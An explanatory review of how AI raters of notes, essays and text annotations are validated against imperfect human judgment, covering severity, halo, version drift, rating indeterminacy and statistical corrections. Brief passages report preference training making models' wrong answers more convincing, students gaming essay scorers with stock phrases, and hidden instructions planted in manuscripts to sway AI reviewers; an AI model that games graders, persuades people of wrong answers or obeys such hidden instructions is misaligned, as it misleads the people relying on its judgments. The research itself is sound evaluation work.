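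AI notes have since become much more common. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the platform's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. One of its two writing models learned from what people had found helpful. A separate model picks the best of up to three drafts by predicted helpfulness, and another rejects notes that seem unlikely to earn a helpful rating. A further filter checks whether the cited sources contain the images or events in question.

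This system optimizes for approval at almost every stage. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, evaluate it by ratings, speed and reach. They cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. That is good evidence that helpful notes used to be accurate, but people wrote those notes before any model was trained to win their approval. A similar audit of the AI writer's notes would show whether they are as accurate.

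Some evidence suggests that raters respond to substance. X has AI-drafted notes that contributors can help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 211,850 ratings and suggestions on these notes. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about policy. Helpfulness rose most after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim, although this result is based on only 285 revisions.

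### Convincing or checkable

Human and AI raters of notes often have little to go on except the explanation they are given. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. One AI reader judged each answer without the model's justification, and another judged it with the justification. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first reader judged it correctly, then averaged the second reader's accuracy across the groups. Because the groups count equally, a reader who believes every answer scores 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right.

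More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because readers were worse at spotting their wrong answers. Training had the same effect in one small model, where a stage that rewarded preferred answers reduced readers' accuracy on wrong answers that had fooled the first reader, from 72% to 60% on grade-school math. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes mistakes sound more convincing. The difference between models may also arise because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot however the model explains its answer.

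Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style or adding expressions of doubt didn't reliably help, but adding new information did. In math, this meant comparing an answer with the model's other attempts and pointing out where they disagreed. For factual questions, having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. An AI rater that judges whether an account is well supported will therefore probably need evidence beyond the account itself.

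The evidence from human judges is more limited. Nineteen students judged math answers correctly 84% of the time without justifications and 81% with them. Each student rated only eight answers per condition, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly nine points, and the justifications could have raised or lowered accuracy.

### When rating services differ

NewsGuard emphasizes editorial standards and transparency, while MBFC's credibility rating also considers political bias and an outlet's age and traffic. A new, openly partisan outlet that reports accurately could therefore score well with one service and poorly with the other, in which case no AI rater could agree with both.

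Researchers can check whether a result depends on which rating service they use. Li and Bakker first used MBFC to compare the sources cited in AI and human notes, then repeated the comparison with an average of six expert ratings. The AI notes' sources scored higher both times, though only by 0.79 to 0.75 on the averaged scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Even the averaged ratings covered only 42% of the links in human notes, partly because people often linked to posts on X. A link without an outlet rating, such as one to an eyewitness video, may still be the best evidence available.

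Averaging also can't remove a bias that the services share. Loru and colleagues measured the models' political errors against NewsGuard's ratings. If NewsGuard were too generous to right-leaning outlets, the models' lower ratings would be partly correct, and if it were too harsh, the models would be more biased than they appear. To find out, researchers could draw random factual claims from each outlet's articles, remove the outlet's name and check the claims against public records. This would test the outlets' factual accuracy, but whether an outlet chooses its stories fairly would remain a judgment on which even careful human raters disagree.

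## Agreement studies of students' understanding and essays

A student who understands inflation can explain it to a friend, apply it to an unfamiliar case and notice when a newspaper gets it wrong. An essay shows only a little of this. Students can write a good essay by memorizing a model answer, or a poor one on a subject they understand well because they are short of time or writing in a second language. An essay is therefore imperfect evidence of understanding, and a rater who judges it correctly can still be wrong about how well the student understands the subject.

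Programs have marked essays since Project Essay Grade in the 1960s. E-rater, from the late 1990s, relied on features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. Critics objected that students could game such programs, as *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) recounts. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes how repeating whole paragraphs or inserting stock phrases such as "on the other hand" raised scores.

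### Severity

In August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli tested AI essay markers with methods developed for human markers. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules, then had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba score each essay three times. The 977 Portuguese essays, already marked by online correction services, were practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The 1,400 English essays came from a 2012 competition, and two trained raters had scored each one.

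Severity is how harshly a rater marks work of a given quality. Suppose two markers put ten essays in the same order, but one gives them 500 to 700 points and the other 300 to 500. With a pass mark of 600, the first passes about half the class and the second fails everyone. In the audit, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks on the Brazilian essays and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points out of 1,000. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a school could not tell from a model's correlation how severely it marks.

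On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the harshest and most lenient of 11 raters will usually differ more than two raters do. Training is also partly meant to make human raters equally strict. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, which allow for the number of raters, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' did.

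Judged against the human marks, with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays and wrongly passed 1%. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the model's average error and corrected for it. After the correction, the model wrongly failed 10% of the essays and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of them.

A single correction can't work well if a model's severity depends on the quality of the essay. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is due to chance, because some of the essays with the highest human marks were marked too high by luck, and any second marker will tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models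 with the other rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four tasks, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

### Halo

Halo is the tendency for one good trait to raise the scores for others. For example, a marker impressed by an essay's elegant sentences might give it 160 points for evidence that deserves 80. But sub-scores can also correlate because good writers tend to be good at several things. To separate these two causes, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part of each sub-score explained by the essay's overall quality, then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated.

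In the pre-registered comparison, this correlation averaged 0.26 for models scoring Portuguese essays and 0.15 for people scoring English ones, so the gap may not reflect extra halo in the models. When models and human raters scored the same traits on the same English essays, the models' median was 0.19 on one task, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking six cheap models for each trait in a separate request cut their median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. That test measured only halo, so the separate scores may differ more from one another without being more accurate.

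### Reliability and new model versions

Most of the models needed only one run for a reliable score, but reliability here means consistency, not accuracy. A model that gives an essay 510 points one day and 515 the next is reliable even if the correct score is 650. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the best model's typical error with the typical difference between the two human raters. The model's error was slightly smaller than that difference on one task and 1.3 to 1.9 times as large on the other three.

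If a school switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between one year and the next, its average essay mark would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the students wrote equally well. Amazon's newer Nova Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions. Severity changed in all five, in no consistent direction, and agreement with the human marks changed in four. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study. Human markers also drift, but an exam board rarely replaces all of them at once.

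Schools can catch most of these changes by having the old and new versions score the same 20 essays. This check detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays.

### University essays

How harshly these models mark depends on the task and the rubric. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays higher marks on average than people did. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the English rubric changed which models were the strictest.

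Gaggioli and colleagues studied 67 project proposals from a master's course in psychology in Milan, each 2,500 to 3,000 words long. Five models each scored every proposal three times for relevance, coherence, originality and feasibility. The human totals averaged 26.3 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 29.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it rated nearly every proposal excellent. Agreement with the human scores was low for all five models.

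Gaggioli and colleagues describe the models as highly consistent in one place and report weak reliability in another. Both can be true, because Claude's totals all fell between 28 and 30, so small fluctuations could change the order of the proposals. The human scores are also an uncertain standard, because two experts marked the proposals but nobody recorded who gave which score, so their agreement is unknown.

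Newer models have also struggled. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading systems gave the same degree class as human markers about half the time on more than 750 undergraduate essays, and often misjudged the best and worst. Judging the systems fairly would require knowing how common each class was and how often two human markers agree.

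### Replacing one human rater

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) studied critical online reasoning, the ability to find, assess and use information from the web. German students had searched online and written short answers to economics and medical tasks, such as listing arguments for and against personalized nudges to save energy, or advising on a toddler's ear infection. Two to five trained raters had scored each of the 631 answers on criteria that were mostly yes-or-no questions.

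The researchers replaced one rater at a time with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. They tested 15 openly available models with many prompts. For 91 of 103 criteria, including an overall score for each task, at least one combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement. The "ensemble" in the title means choosing the best combination for each criterion, not pooling the models' votes.

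This result is a best case, since about 85% of the replacements lowered agreement. Baumartz and colleagues tried about 200 replacements per criterion and chose the best using the same answers on which they measured agreement. If each replacement had an independent 1% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The real chance is lower because similar models and prompts succeed or fail together, but a school should still test its chosen combination on new answers.

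Agreement among the human raters was also a low standard for the models to meet. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria reached even tentatively acceptable agreement. Agreement on whether the answers about nudging reached a conclusion was barely above chance, apparently because one rater applied the criterion differently from the others. Almost any sensible substitute for such a rater would raise agreement. Replacing two raters with models worked for 93 criteria, though partly because models tend to agree with one another.

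The study also left out two criteria about the sources students had consulted, because checking them would have required giving the models web access and exposing the students' searches. The scores therefore measure how students argued from their sources but not how well they chose them, which is a large part of critical reasoning.

### Whether the rubric controls the score

A prompt can list separate criteria without each having its own effect on the score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate effects in 25 small base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese English test and had another model spoil them in one respect at a time. For grammar, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give."

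They then compared each base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the original and spoiled answers. They used the average difference as a "direction" for grammar and did the same for five other criteria. Adding a direction to a model's activations usually raised the score. If the criteria worked separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with spoiled grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. On average, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than the others did, on a scale of up to 6. This difference was less than 2% of the matching direction's total effect. The spelling and punctuation direction had the largest effect, while the direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect.

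Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one control. But they measured only an overall score, and strengthening any one direction would also raise that score if the model judged grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the results. A better test would be to have the model score each criterion and check whether strengthening the grammar direction raises the grammar score most. The models also agreed only modestly with human raters (median correlation 0.41), although the seven best models showed the same pattern. AI raters trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

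### Comparing reasons

Models can also explain their scores, so researchers can compare their reasons with those of human raters. For *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models score 30 emails that American students had written in Chinese. GPT-4o's weighted kappa was 0.86 with one human rater and 0.90 with the other, compared with 0.87 between the two raters. The researchers then used a program to convert each explanation into a list of numbers and measured how similar the models' explanations were to the first rater's.

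The models' explanations were no closer to the raters' when the scores matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average similarity was 0.57 when its score equaled the rater's and 0.62 when they differed by a point. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the raters much less than GPT-4o did, but on emails where the scores differed by a point, its explanations were closer to the rater's (0.61 compared with 0.46).

This suggests that a model can give the same mark as a teacher for different reasons, but the measure mostly detects shared topics and wording, so praise and criticism of the same verb forms can look alike. Hua and colleagues also removed common function words before making the comparison, using a standard list that includes "not." They had no explanations from the second rater, so they couldn't tell how similar two people's reasons usually are.

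### Valid for what purpose

Measurement researchers such as Michael Kane argue that a score is valid only for a particular use. In argument-based validity, people who want to use a score state what they will conclude from it, then collect evidence for each step from the score to that conclusion. Ratings of a lesson might be good enough to help a teacher reflect on it but not to decide a promotion.

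In *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, Tran, Pierce and colleagues applied this approach to 112 transcripts of English lessons in Texas. The lessons came from a randomized trial of online teacher coaching, with 8 teachers in the coached group and 23 in the control group. Human raters had scored the discussions from 1 to 4 on qualities such as whether students supported their claims with evidence. The researchers wanted to use AI scores to find out whether the coaching worked, so they checked whether those scores led to the same conclusion as the human ones.

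They used two older open models, Mistral and Vicuna. When asked to score a whole transcript, the models agreed poorly with the human raters (weighted kappa of at most 0.50). Two other methods worked better. In one, the model answered yes or no about each turn, and in the other it extracted examples from longer passages. A program then counted the results. With ten worked examples in the prompt, these methods generally agreed with the human raters better than an earlier BERT-based program did. The table shows the estimated effect of coaching on the growth of the scores, with standard errors in parentheses and asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

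| Scores from | Students' use of evidence | Overall discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.30 (0.82)* | 1.29 (0.40)* |
| BERT-based program | 1.77 (0.70)* | 1.21 (0.32)* |
| Mistral, turn by turn | 2.04 (0.79)* | 0.85 (0.32)* |
| Mistral, extracted examples | 1.55 (0.76) | 0.61 (0.39) |
| Vicuna, turn by turn | 1.64 (0.79)* | 0.13 (0.37) |
| Vicuna, extracted examples | 2.03 (0.76)* | 0.71 (0.44) |

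Only one of the four LLM methods reproduced both findings, while the BERT-based program reproduced both despite its lower agreement. A researcher who chose a rater by agreement alone could have concluded that coaching had no clear effect on discussion quality. However, all the estimates are imprecise because only eight teachers were coached. The unsuccessful methods' estimates are still in the right direction, and most are compatible with a real effect.

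### Scores and later learning

Tran and colleagues tested whether AI scores could replace human scores of classroom talk, not whether either predicts what students learn. Comparing the scores with a teacher's value added could test this. Value added is how much a teacher's students improve over a year compared with what their earlier results and circumstances would predict. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to use value added as a benchmark for language models' output about recorded lessons. Value added is a demanding benchmark for a rating of one lesson because it reflects everything a teacher does in a year, along with some statistical noise.

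A plausible sign of good teaching may not predict learning. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) compares how much help an AI tutor gave students with their results on three exams, which they took without AI. The number of replies that solved the problem for the student, or that gave little help, explained at most an additional 0.7% of the variation in exam scores. Struggling students may ask for more help, which could hide a real effect. Still, ratings that rewarded tutors for holding back answers would have barely predicted exam results in this course. Assignment scores would also have been a poor check, because they averaged about 95%.

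### Essays written to raise the score

The old tricks seem to work less well on newer systems. Walsh and Ivan tested the scoring system of their employer, the testing company Acuity Insights. The system uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant behavior in short answers about workplace and personal dilemmas. They altered 545 student answers and had the system score them again on its five-point scale. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas the same trick had raised scores in an earlier system by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average score. The system also tolerated random errors in up to about 30% of the characters.

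Ending the answer with "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" did help, raising the average score to 3.28. The spread of scores also shrank, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. The effect is small, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence. A tutoring company could try hundreds and teach its students the best ones. Walsh and Ivan also didn't test hidden instructions to the model, which some researchers have put in manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

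Making a rater harder to fool wouldn't be enough if students have AI write their essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used a language model to score college applicants' essays on seven dimensions, including grammar, style and clarity, and weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers. Scores rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants and in the most recent years, when AI use was highest. The essays may have improved, but the applicants are unlikely to have become so much better at writing in those few years. Closer agreement with the admissions officers would not show which applicants could have written such an essay alone.

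## How to validate an AI rater when human judgment is itself imperfect

Most agreement studies treat human ratings as the right answer, even when the people who gave them disagreed with each other. If an AI rater's ratings differ from the human ones, the AI may be wrong, the people may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one good answer.

### Carelessness, disagreement and shared bias

Suppose ten people rate how respectful a misspelled comment is on a scale from 1 to 5: "Bless her, the mayor did her best with the buget." One of them is tired and clicks the wrong number. Some of the others read it as sincere thanks and give it a 4, while the rest read it as sarcasm and give it a 2. All ten also tend to rate misspelled comments about half a point too low without noticing.

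Averaging removes most of the error from carelessness. If each person's slips are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging ten ratings reduces it to about 0.3. The bias against misspelling remains because everyone shares it, so the average of a thousand ratings of a misspelled comment would still be half a point too low. Averaging also hides the disagreement about sarcasm. It produces a score near 3, which fits neither reading and is the score everyone would give a bland comment.

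A researcher can partly separate slips from considered readings by asking the same people to rate the text again a few weeks later, since considered readings will mostly stay the same and slips mostly won't. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study of life stories, people agreed with their own earlier choices more often than with another person's, so some of the disagreement between people reflected lasting differences in what they want. Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ones or with each other's can't detect a bias they all share, because they repeat it and agree on it.

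### The ceiling that noise sets

Carelessness limits how closely even an excellent AI rater can match people. If the random errors in the human and AI scores are independent, test theory gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × AI reliability)

Suppose an AI rater's scores would correlate at 0.9 with human ratings if neither were noisy, and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64. AI scores also vary between runs, as *Rating Roulette* documents, so suppose their reliability is 0.90. The researcher will then observe a correlation of only 0.9 × √(0.64 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.76.

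If the researcher averaged three people's ratings for each text, human reliability would rise to 0.84 and the observed correlation to 0.78, even though the AI rater hadn't changed. Correlations from studies with different numbers of annotators are therefore hard to compare directly.

The formula also helps explain why AI raters often agree with people more than people agree with one another. Two people whose ratings have a reliability of 0.64 correlate at 0.64, below the AI rater's 0.68. With these reliabilities, any AI rater with a true correlation above about 0.84 would exceed the agreement between two people, partly because its scores are steadier than one person's. It could still do worse than a small group, as GPT-4 did against groups of three annotators in Gelauff and colleagues' study.

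Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to base their expectations for a model on how well people agree. In their main example, four experts rated the specificity of students' study goals with an agreement score above 0.85, so Fang and colleagues expected a similar score from a model. If that score is a correlation, the formula allows a perfectly consistent model to reach 0.92, the square root of 0.85.

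A researcher can also reverse the formula and divide 0.68 by 0.76 to recover the true correlation of 0.9. But this is the correlation with what such raters would say on average, which may differ from the quality itself. A bias that people share makes their ratings agree, so it counts toward their reliability. A model with the same bias gets a higher correlation. The formula also treats principled disagreement as noise, so the more people differ over what the question means, the more the correction raises the model's result.

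When researchers choose the best of many prompts using the same texts they use to measure agreement, as Baumartz and colleagues did, noise can also make a rater look better than it is. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10% to 20% of the labeled texts to write prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among them, and 20% to 30% to measure how well the chosen one works.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

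Most studies make raters choose a single answer, a format known as forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare it with asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. In their illustration of a yes-or-no question, 20% of raters accept only "yes," 50% accept only "no," and 30% accept both. If those who accept both split evenly when they have to choose, 35% of all raters will answer "yes":

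0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.35

The numbers 1, 0 and 0.5 come from what Guerdan and colleagues call the forced-choice translation matrix. It gives the probability that a rater who accepts a certain set of answers will pick each answer when only one is allowed. A model has its own matrix, and even if it accepts the same answers as people do, it may choose differently among them.

If 35% of raters choose "yes" when forced to pick "yes" or "no," that figure alone doesn't show how many would accept each answer. This could happen if 35% accept only "yes" and the rest accept only "no," or if 70% accept both and split evenly between them, while 30% accept only "no." Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. A platform that hides comments at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should keep this one in the first case and hide it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues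 prove that forced choices reveal which answers people find reasonable only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several seem right.

Making people choose one label when more than one is reasonable can reverse the ranking of two AI raters. Suppose people read 100 comments. They find only one label reasonable for 80 of them, but find both "respectful" and "disrespectful" reasonable for the other 20. When they have to choose, they give those 20 the benefit of the doubt and call them respectful.

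| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 clear comments | 5 wrong | None wrong |
| The 20 doubtful comments | Recognizes only "respectful" | Recognizes both labels, but picks "disrespectful" when forced |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 95% | 80% |
| Agreement on which comments could reasonably count as disrespectful | 75% | 100% |

A forum that wants a moderator to review every comment that could reasonably cause offense needs Rater B, but an ordinary agreement study would rank Rater A higher.

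In experiments with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual methods could select a rater that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected. Models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, for example, the estimated chance that a model that answered "no" would also accept "yes" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, while Mistral Small came seventh of eight. But Mistral Small was best at deciding which comments to filter out, and Claude did 30% worse on that task.

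Because the datasets contained only people's forced choices, these figures depend on a guess about how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic." Guerdan and colleagues tried values in the range they had measured for the models. In a separate analysis of the toxicity data with five models, they assumed that people who chose "not toxic" would never have accepted "toxic," and Mistral Small's filtering decisions were then 90% worse than Claude's. The work shows convincingly that forced-choice agreement can mislead, but it doesn't establish which of these models judges toxicity better. That would require asking people which labels they find reasonable.

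The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Researchers can also write clearer rules. For example, the codebook in Liu's study of parliamentary speeches could have said whether engaging with an objection counts if the speaker never names it. Where clear rules aren't possible, researchers can ask raters for every reasonable answer, although this takes more effort.

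Researchers who already have forced-choice data can have people rate a small subset both ways and estimate the translation matrix from it. In the experiments, using 100 such texts worked almost as well as having complete data. But both the experiments and the method assume that people resolve doubt the same way for every text in a task. Real raters might give politicians the benefit of the doubt less often than they give it to private citizens, and the method would then work less well.

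If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distributions of answers, not only the most common answer. For the comment that 35% of people called toxic, one model might answer "toxic" in 10% of runs and another in 60%. The first model's most common answer matches the majority's, but Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure they recommend, rates that model as the worse match (0.23 compared with 0.13, where lower is better). This is because the model so rarely gives an answer that about a third of people chose.

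The whole method applies to labels and short scales, not to scores such as 73 out of 100.

### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

Researchers often need an average or a comparison between groups, which they can correct by measuring an AI rater's average error on a small sample and subtracting it. Suppose an AI rater scores 100,000 comments for respect on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.62. People then rate 200 of those comments, chosen at random. On those 200, the AI scores average 0.60 and the human ratings average 0.52, so the AI scores are too high by 0.08 on average. The corrected estimate for all 100,000 comments is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

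This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. The human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 0.52. But the AI scores average 0.60 in the sample and 0.62 overall, which suggests that the sampled comments were slightly less respectful than the rest, and the correction adjusts for this.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the AI scores follow the human ones. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences between AI and human ratings have one of 0.15, the correction reduces the margin of error from ±0.035 to ±0.021. Without the AI scores, that precision would take about 560 human ratings. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, these standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.82 between them. With the same equal spread but a correlation below 0.5, the differences would vary more than the human ratings do, and the researcher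 would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI scores.

Design-based supervised learning lowers this risk. It first uses the human-rated texts to learn how best to predict a person's rating from the AI score and other facts about the text, such as the website it came from. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, describe both methods with one formula:

corrected score = prediction + (human rating − prediction) / chance of a human check

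The last term applies only to texts that people rated. Suppose people check one comment in ten, and one checked comment has a predicted score of 0.7 and a human rating of 0.5. Its corrected score is 0.7 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.3. That score is meaningless for a single comment, but the correction also accounts for errors on nine unchecked comments, and the scores are right on average. The researcher has to know the probability that each text is checked. If moderators instead pick comments whose scores look wrong, the correction will usually be too large.

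The corrected average can also stay accurate when writers adapt to the score, as long as people keep rating new random samples, because a correction of 0.08 measured in January may be far too small by June. But the method corrects averages and comparisons between groups, so it can't stop a misleading comment from reaching the top of a ranking.

### What goes wrong without a correction

Errors that are the same for everyone often do little harm to comparisons. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, adding one point to everyone's score left the estimated slope between the score and student performance at 0.49, while random errors reduced it to 0.29. The most dangerous errors are those that differ between the groups being compared, because they can make the groups look different when they are not.

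Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, either on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

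The larger models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half, averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference. The risk was about 5% for detecting humor but over 65% for some models when they classified political ideology or how a text frames an issue. It approached 70% for results near the significance threshold. Some of these errors are minor, since a result whose p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051 is no longer significant even though the evidence has barely changed.

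For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, a researcher could still find one by trying different combinations of model and prompt. Such a high rate is unsurprising given the number of combinations. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give at least 90, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Researchers can prevent this kind of selection by committing to a model and prompt before they see the results.

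Adding human labels to AI labels without a statistical correction left a false-positive rate of 30% to 40%. Using 100 human labels and no AI labels reduced it to about 10%, which Baumann and colleagues present as an argument for small human samples. But a sample that small misses most real differences. If 40% of one group's texts and 50% of another's have some feature, a study with 50 texts from each would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. The statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

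The models in that study are now old, and its human labels were unusually clean because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed. This let them treat the remaining labels as correct, but it also removed many of the texts that are hardest to judge. They report that the risk of wrong conclusions was unrelated to how well people agreed on a task. However, agreement after filtering was perfect or nearly perfect on many tasks, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

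### Keeping the model's uncertainty

Wang and Li found that researchers can easily improve the corrections by using a model's probability for every label. Researchers usually keep only the most likely label, so a comment that the model rates 51% likely to be hate speech gets the same label as one it rates 98% likely. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of every label on news sentences, online comments and reports of American protests, then compared the full probabilities with the most likely label alone.

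The probabilities gave better estimates than the labels in all nine comparisons with human correction, but in only five without it. They reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with the simple correction and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. In the examples that Wang and Li highlight, researchers would have needed up to about 13% more human annotations to get the same accuracy from the labels alone. These gains are modest but require almost no additional resources.

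The probabilities help because they partly reflect how divided people are. For example, when a model labeled a news sentence factual with higher probability, more human annotators usually agreed with the label. This didn't hold for sentences labeled as a mixture of fact and opinion.

Wang and Li also found that correction can make estimates less accurate. On the online comments, the simple correction with probabilities from Luna or Qwen gave larger errors than using the human labels alone (5.8 and 5.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2). On the protest reports, all three models' uncorrected probabilities gave smaller errors (3.5 to 4.1 points) than the best corrected estimates (4.1 to 4.3). The models' bias on these reports was apparently smaller than the noise added by a correction based on 450 labels. A researcher can't know in advance whether the bias will be that small, and uncorrected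 bias doesn't shrink as the number of texts grows.

No correction can be more accurate than the human ratings it relies on, and Wang and Li note that it can't remove errors those ratings share. Suppose the true average for the 200 comments in the earlier example was 0.60, and the people who rated them were too harsh on informal language. Then the AI rater would have been right about those comments, and the correction would have replaced its estimate with a worse one. The narrower margin of error would make the wrong answer look more certain.

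### Checks against outcomes

Researchers can check whether the human labels deserve this trust by comparing them with an outcome outside the ratings. Hobbs and Ong found that open answers about living well tracked health, wealth and social ties about as well as rating scales did. They also had a language model from 2019 score how much each of 1,044 answers was about thriving, struggling or suffering, and had research assistants label the same answers by hand. Agreement was 0.58 between two assistants and 0.39 between the assistants and the model.

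The model was the worse rater when judged by agreement. But once Hobbs and Ong adjusted the hand labels for the length of the answers, those labels were related somewhat more weakly to the outside variables than the model's scores were. The assistants had rated longer answers as showing lower wellbeing, although people who wrote more rated their own wellbeing slightly higher. The model made other mistakes, such as associating mentions of religion with lower wellbeing, perhaps because people often write about prayer in a crisis, whereas these participants were more likely describing a daily habit.

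The participants' later deaths provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Higher scores from the model went with a lower risk of death, and the relationship was about as strong as for the questionnaires. But the relationship wasn't statistically significant for answers shorter than the median.

Predicting an outcome doesn't prove that a rater is valid. A rater that gave higher scores to educated writing would also predict health and wealth, so a fair test is whether scores still predict the outcome among people with similar education and income. Hobbs and Ong's mortality result is more convincing because they controlled for such factors.

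Outcome studies also need many participants. Suppose an AI score correlates with later health at 0.30 and a human rating at 0.24. If the errors in both are unrelated to health, the AI score is the more valid measure. But in a study the size of Hobbs and Ong's, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.06, as large as the difference.

### Information about a hidden trait

When no outcome is available, researchers can check whether an AI score adds to what an established questionnaire reveals. Item response theory, which many testing companies use, treats a quality such as depression as a hidden trait, θ, that influences how people answer each question. In a common version, the probability that someone answers "yes" is

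P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the trait level at which half of people answer "yes," and a is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. The question's information, or its contribution to the precision of the estimate, is a² × P × (1 − P). At θ = b, where P = 0.5, a question with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information, four times the 0.25 provided by a question with a = 1.

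Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data*, used this idea to choose AI scores without human labels for the texts. They had 693 Chinese high-school students answer a depression questionnaire, write an essay and complete 12 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored each of the 13 texts for depression with four simple prompts, producing 52 candidate scores. The researchers treated each score as an extra question, calculated how much information it gave about the trait the questionnaire measured, and kept the best score for each text.

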